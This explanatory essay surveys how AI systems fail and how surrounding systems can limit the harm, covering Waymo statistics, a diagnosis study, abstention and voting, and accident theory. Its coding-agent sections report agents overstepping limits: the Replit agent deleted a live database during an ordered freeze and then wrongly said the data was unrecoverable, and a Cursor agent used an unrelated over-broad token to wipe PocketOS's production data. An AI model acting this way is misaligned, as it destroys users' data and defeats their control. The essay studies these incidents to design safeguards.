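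The record is too short to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would have roughly a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths.

In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal errors that people make, but it provides little evidence about fatal errors that only the software would make, because human driving caused all the crashes.

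A crash rate also gives little information about the errors that remain. Waymo's injury crash rate was 96% below the human rate at intersections but only 48% below it for front-to-rear crashes, which now make up about half of its injury crashes. The totals do not show how many of these crashes a competent driver would have avoided. They also leave out some bad decisions. The robotaxi in the flood, for example, hurt nobody, so it would not be counted as an injury crash. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, argue that keeping a car from crashing is a different job from keeping its riders safe.

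Supporters of the second view can accept all this and still favour the cars, because a passenger who does not take a robotaxi will probably travel with a human driver. Human drivers make more errors overall, even if those errors are easier to understand. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

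### The Microsoft diagnosis study

The evidence from medicine is more striking but further from real practice. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. The system and a group of doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

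DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes how MAI-DxO works. A single language model plays five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in whatever diagnosis the others favour. In one case, a patient kept falling over, bruised easily and was losing teeth. The language model GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possible cause because the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

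The averages don't show whether the doctors were right on the cases the system got wrong. On 304 hard cases, the system's 83% accuracy means about 52 failures, and the doctors' 36% means about 109 correct answers. Those 109 could include all 52 of the system's failures or none of them without changing either average.

The hard cases are also a poor place to look for disastrous errors, because the doctors got most of them wrong too. The emergency cases are more relevant, but an 80% score does not show whether the wrong guesses were reasonable or absurd.

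A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee that a patient recovers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, against 55% for doctors. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, a senior doctor at Mount Sinai Health System who did not work on that study, calls the model "quite accurate". But he adds that outcomes in real clinical medicine are subtler than a final diagnosis, and that nobody yet knows how to fit such a model into hospital work so that it improves care.

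### Abstaining, checking and voting

Engineers can also make a system safer without improving its model, for example by letting it abstain, which means passing uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of *C*, a referral causes a loss of *c*, and the system's chance of being wrong on a case is *p*. Answering causes an average loss of *p* × *C*, so the system should answer only when this is less than *c*. If missing a fracture is 1,000 times as bad as asking a radiologist, the system should refer every scan on which its chance of error is above 0.1%.

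Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose such a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. On ImageNet photographs, they could hold a network's error rate to 2%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses. To do this, the network had to decline to classify about 40% of the images. The guarantee depends on future images resembling those used to set the cut-off. Waymo's cars have a form of abstention too, since they can ask a remote human for information in unusual situations.

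Abstaining works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If a network makes 100 errors in 10,000 scans, and 80 of them are among the 500 scans it is least confident about, referring those 500 lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.2% on the rest. But the network made the remaining 20 errors with higher confidence, and they may include the worst. Abstaining would have missed most of Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits, because the network that misread them was so confident in its wrong answers.

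A second check can stop some confident errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends "shields", which verify that an action is safe before the AI system carries it out. Its example is an AI system for cooling data centres, which used a shield to help keep conditions within safe limits. A hospital could block any prescription above a maximum dose. The limit would protect patients even if nobody could explain the error.

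But someone has to know in advance what a dangerous output looks like. A simple rule can set a maximum dose, but none would have caught the missed hip fracture, because the checker would have had to read the X-ray. MAI-DxO's internal critic is more flexible than a fixed rule, but the same model plays both the critic and the doctors it criticises, so the critic may miss the same errors they do.

Voting is a third remedy. A system answers the same question several times, and the user takes the majority answer. Suppose there are five runs and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong if at least three runs are wrong. Exactly three can be wrong in ten different combinations, exactly four in five combinations, and all five in only one, so the chance of a wrong majority is

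10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. Five mediocre runs therefore make less than a tenth as many errors as one. With eleven runs, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that an error in one run doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong on the same question. Repeated runs of one model often break this assumption. Suppose a model gets 2% of questions wrong every time because it has learned something false, and random slips on the rest bring its total error rate to 10%. Five-way voting would cut the total only to about 2.5%, and no number of extra runs could bring it below 2%. All five runs might agree on the questions the model always gets wrong, which would make those answers look especially trustworthy.

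How much voting across a model's repeated runs can help depends on the model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from inconsistency between runs. Voting works well against random slips but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Combining different models could help more if they fail on different questions.

### Is opacity a double standard?

These remedies reduce errors without explaining them, so critics can still object that nobody can find out why a learned system failed. Defenders of the second view reply that nobody can fully explain a human decision either. In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues agreed that transparency is important but argued that critics expect more of it from algorithms than human decision-makers could provide.

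Zerilli and colleagues argued that an algorithm's decisions should be explained at the same level as a person's. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals instead of physical workings. A judge who explains a sentence, for example, may mention the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Nobody asks what happened in the judge's brain, and the judge couldn't say. On this approach, a rejected borrower should be able to learn that a low income counted against the application, but doesn't need a description of the software's internal calculations.

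The argument relies on evidence that people are often wrong about their own reasons. Much of this evidence goes back to a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

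In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Learning the pair "ocean–moon", for instance, made them more likely to name Tide when the researchers asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students rarely mentioned the words they had learned. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

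Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot directly observe what caused their behaviour, and instead infer a likely cause from common ideas about why people do things. To test this, they described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would have influenced the participants. The outsiders guessed much the same reasons as the participants had given, so the participants seemed to have little extra insight into their own choices.

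Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at once in only about 13% of these rounds. In the others, they usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. One said "I like earrings", although the woman originally chosen wore none.

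The researchers called this choice blindness. The reasons people gave for swapped faces were about as detailed and confident as those they gave for real choices, so a listener could not have told them apart. Hall, Johansson and colleagues also found the effect in politics. Before the Swedish election of 2010, they secretly changed people's answers to a political survey to ones supporting the opposing side. Participants spotted no more than 22% of the changed answers, and many argued for positions they had rejected minutes earlier.

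People may still know their reasons in some cases. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair of identical stockings, and each saw only one arrangement, while the researchers could compare many shoppers. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that psychologists should ask when people have access to their reasons, not whether they ever do. A surgeon who stops an operation because the patient's blood pressure has collapsed can probably explain the decision correctly, but a driver who does not know why they looked away from the road may offer the most plausible explanation and sincerely believe it.

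Engineers can rerun a model on the exact input that led to an error, with one detail changed, whereas a person can't repeat a choice with no memory of the first one. A rerun can therefore identify what triggered an error more reliably than an interview with a person could, though it doesn't explain why the model was disposed to make that error.

### Familiar reasons and answerable people

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in a reply to Zerilli and colleagues, arguing that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people. Part of the case for this is that human errors are more familiar. When a driver says "I didn't see the cyclist", the listener can think of likely causes, such as glare, blind spots or tiredness. An unusual pattern on the cyclist's jacket, which would not affect any human driver, may be the reason a car's software "did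 not see the cyclist", even though the explanation sounds the same.

Uwe Peters added in 2022 that giving reasons can change how people behave afterwards. If a manager tells a rejected applicant that the job needs five years' experience, the manager then has a reason to apply that rule to the next applicant, and colleagues can object if the manager doesn't. An explanation program attached to a model usually has no such effect, because it describes a decision without influencing the next one. Peters warned that people may trust these explanations too much because they expect them to commit the system to the stated reasons, as they would commit a person.

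Later work on choice blindness gives Peters's argument some support. When Johansson and colleagues showed people the same faces again, those who had received the wrong photograph tended to choose the face they had first rejected. Their false account of the first choice had helped to shape the later one. This may make people more predictable, but it doesn't make their account of the first choice true. Peters's argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why people can trust one another in future than as evidence that a review can recover the cause of a past error.

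Organisations can answer for errors in some of the ways that a model can't. A company can explain an error, promise a correction and change every copy of its software, whereas a hospital can't retrain all its doctors at once. But every copy also shares the original fault, so one unexplained fault can endanger patients in thousands of hospitals. This is a reason to demand a better explanation from the company than from one doctor, even if the model's errors and the doctor's are equally hard to explain.

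The double-standard argument works well against a demand for a complete account of every routine decision, which no person could give. It is less persuasive for rare and bizarre errors, because our knowledge of other people helps least in explaining them. If a radiologist missed the badly displaced hip fracture after a night without sleep, the hospital would have a plausible cause and could change the rota. If the network missed it, learning that it "thought the hip was intact" would not help the hospital decide what to change.

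## The view that disasters come from the whole system around the model

Supporters of the third view of disastrous errors treat the model as one part of a larger system, which includes the software around it, the people who use it and the organisation that bought it. They look for the cause of a disaster in how these parts fit together. Their starting point is that people can change the rest of the system even when they can't explain the model's error. For example, a hospital that can't find out why its network missed a broken hip can still arrange for a radiologist to read every scan. Most of their ideas are older than modern AI and come from studies of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works.

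### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had shut. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions that two pressure gauges also gave conflicting information. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

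In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach a sick professor's class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a simple order. A nuclear plant has both properties.

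Perrow doubted that spare parts and extra safety devices would solve the problem, because they make a system more complicated and encourage people to take risks. A safeguard may also fail along with the thing it protects. Suppose a firm has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its database in any year, and a 1 in 100 chance that its backup will be unusable. If the two are independent, it will lose both about once in 10,000 years. But if the backup is on the same disk, whatever destroys the database will probably destroy the backup too, and the risk is close to 1 in 100 again.

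*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies the theory to AI. It argues that modern networks are complex partly because they merge the stages at which people used to check the work. Older translation programs worked in steps, and engineers could test the output of each one. A modern network translates in a single step, so engineers can't catch an error partway through. One such system translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an innocent man's arrest.

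The essay adds two risk factors to Perrow's list. AI is easy to obtain, so many more groups can have an accident with it than with a reactor. It is also incomplete, because it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. In 2023, the researchers thought few AI systems were tightly coupled, but they expected this to change. Today, coding agents (language models that write software and run commands on their own) can act directly on a company's live servers.

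Perrow recommended abandoning technologies whose risks outweigh their benefits and redesigning the rest. Bianchi and colleagues consider it too late to abandon AI, so they recommend keeping the coupling loose. For example, a car that takes spoken orders could ask the user to confirm each order before it acts.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, power grids and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. Dietterich lists five habits they share. Staff study near misses closely and treat a long quiet spell as a reason to look harder for faults. They consider several interpretations of any odd event, and a small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can halt the work.

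Dietterich draws three lessons for AI. Engineers should build systems that fit into a highly reliable team, for instance by watching for anomalies and passing problems to the right person. The systems should also monitor the team and stop operations if people become complacent or inattentive. Nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation can't become highly reliable.

Face recognition shows why the last condition matters. The South Wales Police used it at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, which made up 91% of all alerts. Dietterich thinks a police force could still use the software safely if people checked every alert. The same software could be far more dangerous on an officer's body camera, even if it were just as accurate, because an officer facing someone believed to be armed would have no time to check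 an alert.

Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research may describe the same organisation at different times. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because their shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. A good safety record can therefore help cause the next accident by leaving staff unprepared for an emergency that requires close coordination.

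### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both schools treat coupling as a fixed property of an industry, when designers choose how tightly coupled a system is. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that Perrow's classification predicts accident rates badly. Perrow rated nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He rated manufacturing as low-risk, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

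They also explain the safety of air traffic control differently. Engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving wide gaps between aircraft, so a controller usually has time to correct a mistake.

Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Controllers include people, programs and regulators. Each gives commands and relies on feedback about the result, as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on the misleading light. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a four-step method based on this idea. Analysts first list the losses they cannot accept and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, identify the commands that would be dangerous, and work out what could lead a controller to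 give them. Investigators use a companion method, CAST, to analyse accidents after they happen.

This approach can find dangers even when every part works as its makers intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX had important differences that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a high test score as proof of safety. For example, US health providers chose patients for extra care using a model that estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately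 would not have fixed this.

Leveson and colleagues recommend removing hazards at the design stage where possible. They consider backup parts and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe.

### The Replit deletion

Two accidents with coding agents show how the surrounding system can turn a model's error into a serious loss. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on all changes and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. After database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

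The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. According to The Stack (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that backups existed and that users could restore a whole project with one click. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on restoring data.

The missing barrier was a separation between test and live data. At the time, Replit kept both in one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so an agent with permission to change test records could also delete real ones. The freeze was only an instruction, and no software enforced it.

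Replit responded by giving each app separate development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. The company also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and began work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze. Even so, the same deletion command in a development session would now destroy test records, which would be annoying but not serious.

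### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it came across login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. The AI Incident Database dates the accident to 24 April 2026.

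To do so, the agent searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. The backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

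Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same main events. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but if a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both may be largely right, because most of the narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach but not what it can do there.

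Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere. Railway recovered the data within days, so the lasting harm was much smaller than Crane had feared.

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs, according to its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's access level clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no similar statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

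A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Neither barrier was in place, so the agent's error became an emergency. But the data would also have been safe if the agent had not made the error, so the missing barriers were not necessarily the "real" cause. The practical reason to concentrate on them is that Railway could fix them within days. PocketOS's written rules already prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked, but they had not prevented the deletion. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

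### Why a human supervisor may not catch the error

Another possible barrier is a person who approves each action. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's proposals would be disastrous, and a supervisor reviews 200 a day. A disastrous one will arrive about once every 500 days, after the supervisor has approved roughly 100,000 harmless ones and has little reason to expect the next to be different.

People are bad at watching for rare failures. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved in steps like a clock hand for two hours, and to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to watch a process that hardly ever fails and to take over when it does, and that they do both jobs poorly. Supervisors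 also get less practice at taking over as the machine becomes more reliable.

Even an attentive supervisor may not understand the plan well enough to judge it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes an accident that its author, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, watched happen in February 2026. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists the services it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing services and began creating duplicates. He noticed the long list of new services, stopped the agent, and told it to delete only the duplicates.

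While the agent was working, the user copied over the old state file and didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current one with it. When the agent proposed letting Terraform delete everything it had created, he thought this "looked logical" and let it continue. That would have been sensible with the file he thought was in use, but with the old file the command deleted a live teaching platform that held two and a half years of student work, along with its backup snapshots.

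Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the database a day later from a copy Grigorev couldn't see. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps separate backups, and checks daily that a backup can be restored. Grigorev also blames his earlier choices. The agent had advised him to keep his two projects apart, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev checked the agent's reasoning, which was sound except for one fact that had changed without his knowledge. A list of the services the agent was about to delete would have been more useful, because he would have recognised the live database. This suggests that approval screens should show the consequences of an action, not just a request to go ahead. Crane similarly wants people to type the name of a volume before deleting it.

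In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein considers a proposal to make AI agents the first to respond when a company's software breaks, with people stepping in only if the agents can't fix it. He thinks this will often work, but he predicts that agents will one day meet a problem they can't diagnose and make it worse before anyone joins in. The engineers will then have the harder job of identifying both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents are still working on it. This prediction fits Bainbridge's argument well.

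### Fixing the system without explaining the model

The PocketOS accident is well documented, and the mismatched login details are a likely trigger. Nobody has shown why the model treated deletion as a reasonable repair. Railway didn't need to know why, because a 48-hour delay works equally well against a mistake by an agent, a mistake by an engineer or a thief with a stolen token. More generally, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend looking at the properties of a system near an accident instead of searching for one root cause.

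The drawback of this kind of review is that the model keeps whatever tendency led to the error. Railway can protect only its own customers, so other server owners may each have to learn the same lesson separately. Tom's Hardware has since reported, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

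Critics could object that engineers design barriers against failures they already know about, and they can't list the possible failures of an opaque model. Leveson's method partly answers this because it starts from losses rather than faults. A company doesn't need to predict why an agent might delete its database to know that losing the database would be terrible. Kroll and colleagues add that people knew about the dangers behind many famous disasters, such as the Challenger explosion, but did not act on them.

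Railway's delete command fits that pattern. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee explained that direct commands deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website. The command's documentation already warned of this.

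The objection is stronger when an agent finds a route that the designers overlooked, because a list of unacceptable losses identifies what to protect but not every way an agent could harm it. Railway had a barrier on the website, where people usually deleted things, but the agent bypassed it. Hochstein also mentions an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways no colleague would, and compares it to a teammate breaking through internal security to finish a job.

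Some losses are also hard to define in advance. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used Leveson's method where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. People may disagree about whether a hiring program has treated an applicant unfairly, so it is harder to decide what a barrier should prevent.

Barriers work best when a dangerous action has to pass through a few known points and someone can reverse it, as with deleting data or sending money. They work less well when the harm comes from a wrong answer that looks like any other answer, as with the missed hip fracture. A radiologist who read every scan might catch such an error, but the network would then save the hospital much less work.

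## Are the errors really unlike human errors?

Supporters of the first view think learned systems fail where people would not. Schneier and Sanders argue this from examples, but researchers can also test it by giving people and machines the same questions and comparing which ones each gets wrong. The answer matters because a hospital with good safeguards against human mistakes needs new safeguards only if the machine's mistakes are different.

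### Error consistency

Two deciders with the same accuracy may fail on the same cases or on completely different ones. Error consistency is how far they fail on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it with a formula that social scientists already used to compare pairs of raters:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

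Two deciders agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of cases, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases.

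Over 1,000 cases, each of these deciders makes 100 errors. They would share 10 of them by chance, but with a score of 0.5 they share 55. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), two equally accurate deciders would score 0.5 if one copied the other's answer half the time and answered independently the rest of the time.

The measure ignores which wrong answer each decider gave. If a person calls a wolf a dog and a network calls it a teapot, both answers count as wrong. It also gives a harmless error the same weight as a fatal one.

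### Have image models become more human?

The 2020 study compared 16 image-recognition networks with people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another. On these, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, but ResNet-50, a standard network, scored only 0.068 against people. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored slightly higher, at 0.080, even though it is less accurate on ordinary photographs.

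The networks resembled each other much more closely. Two with quite different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, had an error consistency of 0.793. The pictures were evidently hard for both networks for the same reasons.

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, the more accurate models also made errors more like people's, and some models trained on hundreds of millions of images came close to people in this respect. On the other twelve, which included rotated and low-contrast pictures, the more accurate models' errors were no more like people's than those of the less accurate models.

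Newer models have become more accurate, but their errors have not consistently become more like people's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images with odd distortions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as a photograph rebuilt as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people tested, but error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models.

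Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, also found that no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, though they tested older models. Several models often failed on different pictures from people, but when one of them and a person both mislabelled the same mildly distorted picture, the model chose the person's wrong label almost as often as another person would.

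The most recent test gives the best evidence that the gap can close. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.489. Four recent models reached that level, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.589, with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro between 0.49 and 0.54. All four were also more accurate than the people, but another 30 models were more accurate without reaching the human level of consistency.

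The scores also didn't rise steadily with each release. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.329 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.389, both well below Opus 4.6. Athreya and Malladi suggest that human-like errors depend on how a company trains a model and don't come automatically with accuracy. The gap was already narrowing in 2021 on silhouettes and four other kinds of picture, so the silhouette results may not carry over to the other twelve.

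Eighty pictures are also too few to rank models reliably. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, a score's margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. When they reanalysed that study, they still found the overall gap but could no longer confirm many of the differences between individual models.

Part of the gap may also come from how the score is calculated. Suppose people are right on 90% of pictures and a model on 99%, and people also get wrong every picture the model gets wrong. They would agree on 91% of pictures, as in the earlier example. But the expected agreement is now 89.2%, so the score is only (0.91 − 0.892) ÷ (1 − 0.892) = 0.17. A very accurate model can therefore score low because it avoids most human errors, even if it makes no errors that people don't make.

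### Do adversarial examples affect people?

People are slightly sensitive to some of the changes used in adversarial examples, even though these examples seem to be the clearest case of an inhuman error. By definition, an adversarial example must not mislead a person.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested people on images altered to fool many different vision models. The researchers had adjusted the models to imitate the early stages of human sight. When people saw the images for less than a tenth of a second, the alterations influenced which category they chose. This suggests that a first glance relies on some of the patterns that machines use, but people with more time to look could correct the mistake. The alterations were also larger than in many attacks on machines.

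In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that looked like meaningless patterns but that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, and asked them to guess the network's label. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they were right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they chose from all 48 labels, they were right only about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

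A person can guess that a machine labelled yellow and black stripes a school bus, but the person doesn't see a bus. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people who can recognise such patterns would use them in their own judgments, which the guessing task can't show. Marin Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data from this task in 2020 and ran five further experiments. They concluded that the agreement between people and machines was much weaker than it had seemed, and that it depended on which images the researchers chose and how they asked the question.

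In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They made two altered copies of a photograph of, for example, a vase, each pushing a network towards a different wrong answer. They then asked people which copy looked more like a cat, although neither looked much like one. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. At that size the effect was very small and appeared only across many choices. Nobody mistook the vase for a cat, whereas a network might do so with great confidence.

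These experiments are evidence against the idea that machines respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. They don't show that people make the same errors, because a slight leaning towards "cat" would rarely change what someone did.

### Errors on easy questions

Language models that can answer hard questions still get some easy ones wrong, which people usually don't expect. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including sums, anagrams and questions about geography and science. They sorted the tasks by how hard people would find them. The models made fewer errors on easier tasks, but they made some at every level of difficulty, so there was no level at which a user could safely stop checking. The newer models were also less likely to decline to answer and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer instead.

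That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the strongest model in the study was GPT-4, which came out before "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Recent tests with pictures are mixed on whether the pattern has lasted. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that models from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 describe scenes almost as well as the best human participants, whereas four earlier models did worse than the worst human participants.

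Other tasks that people find easy have remained difficult for AI models. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) describes a test in which people and models had to pick out the object that did not fit the layout of a scene. People were right 79% to 87% of the time, depending on how many objects they had to choose from, and GPT-5 only 24% to 38%. A version of another model, Qwen3, that reasons before answering did no better than the ordinary version. GPT-5 is more than a year old, though, and its successors may do better.

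Athreya and Malladi found failures on an even simpler task, counting the differently coloured groups of dots in a chart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 40 charts wrong, including one with only two colours, although it recognised silhouettes nearly as well as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got nine right, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 28.

These failures show that a machine's abilities can be uneven in a way that would be surprising in a person. But they are common, and a tester could find them in an afternoon, so they are only indirect evidence about disastrous errors, which happen on a task the system almost always gets right.

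### Do different models make the same errors?

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's output. This works only if the checker detects the errors, so it matters whether the two models fail on the same questions.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined how 37 models did on an exam of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

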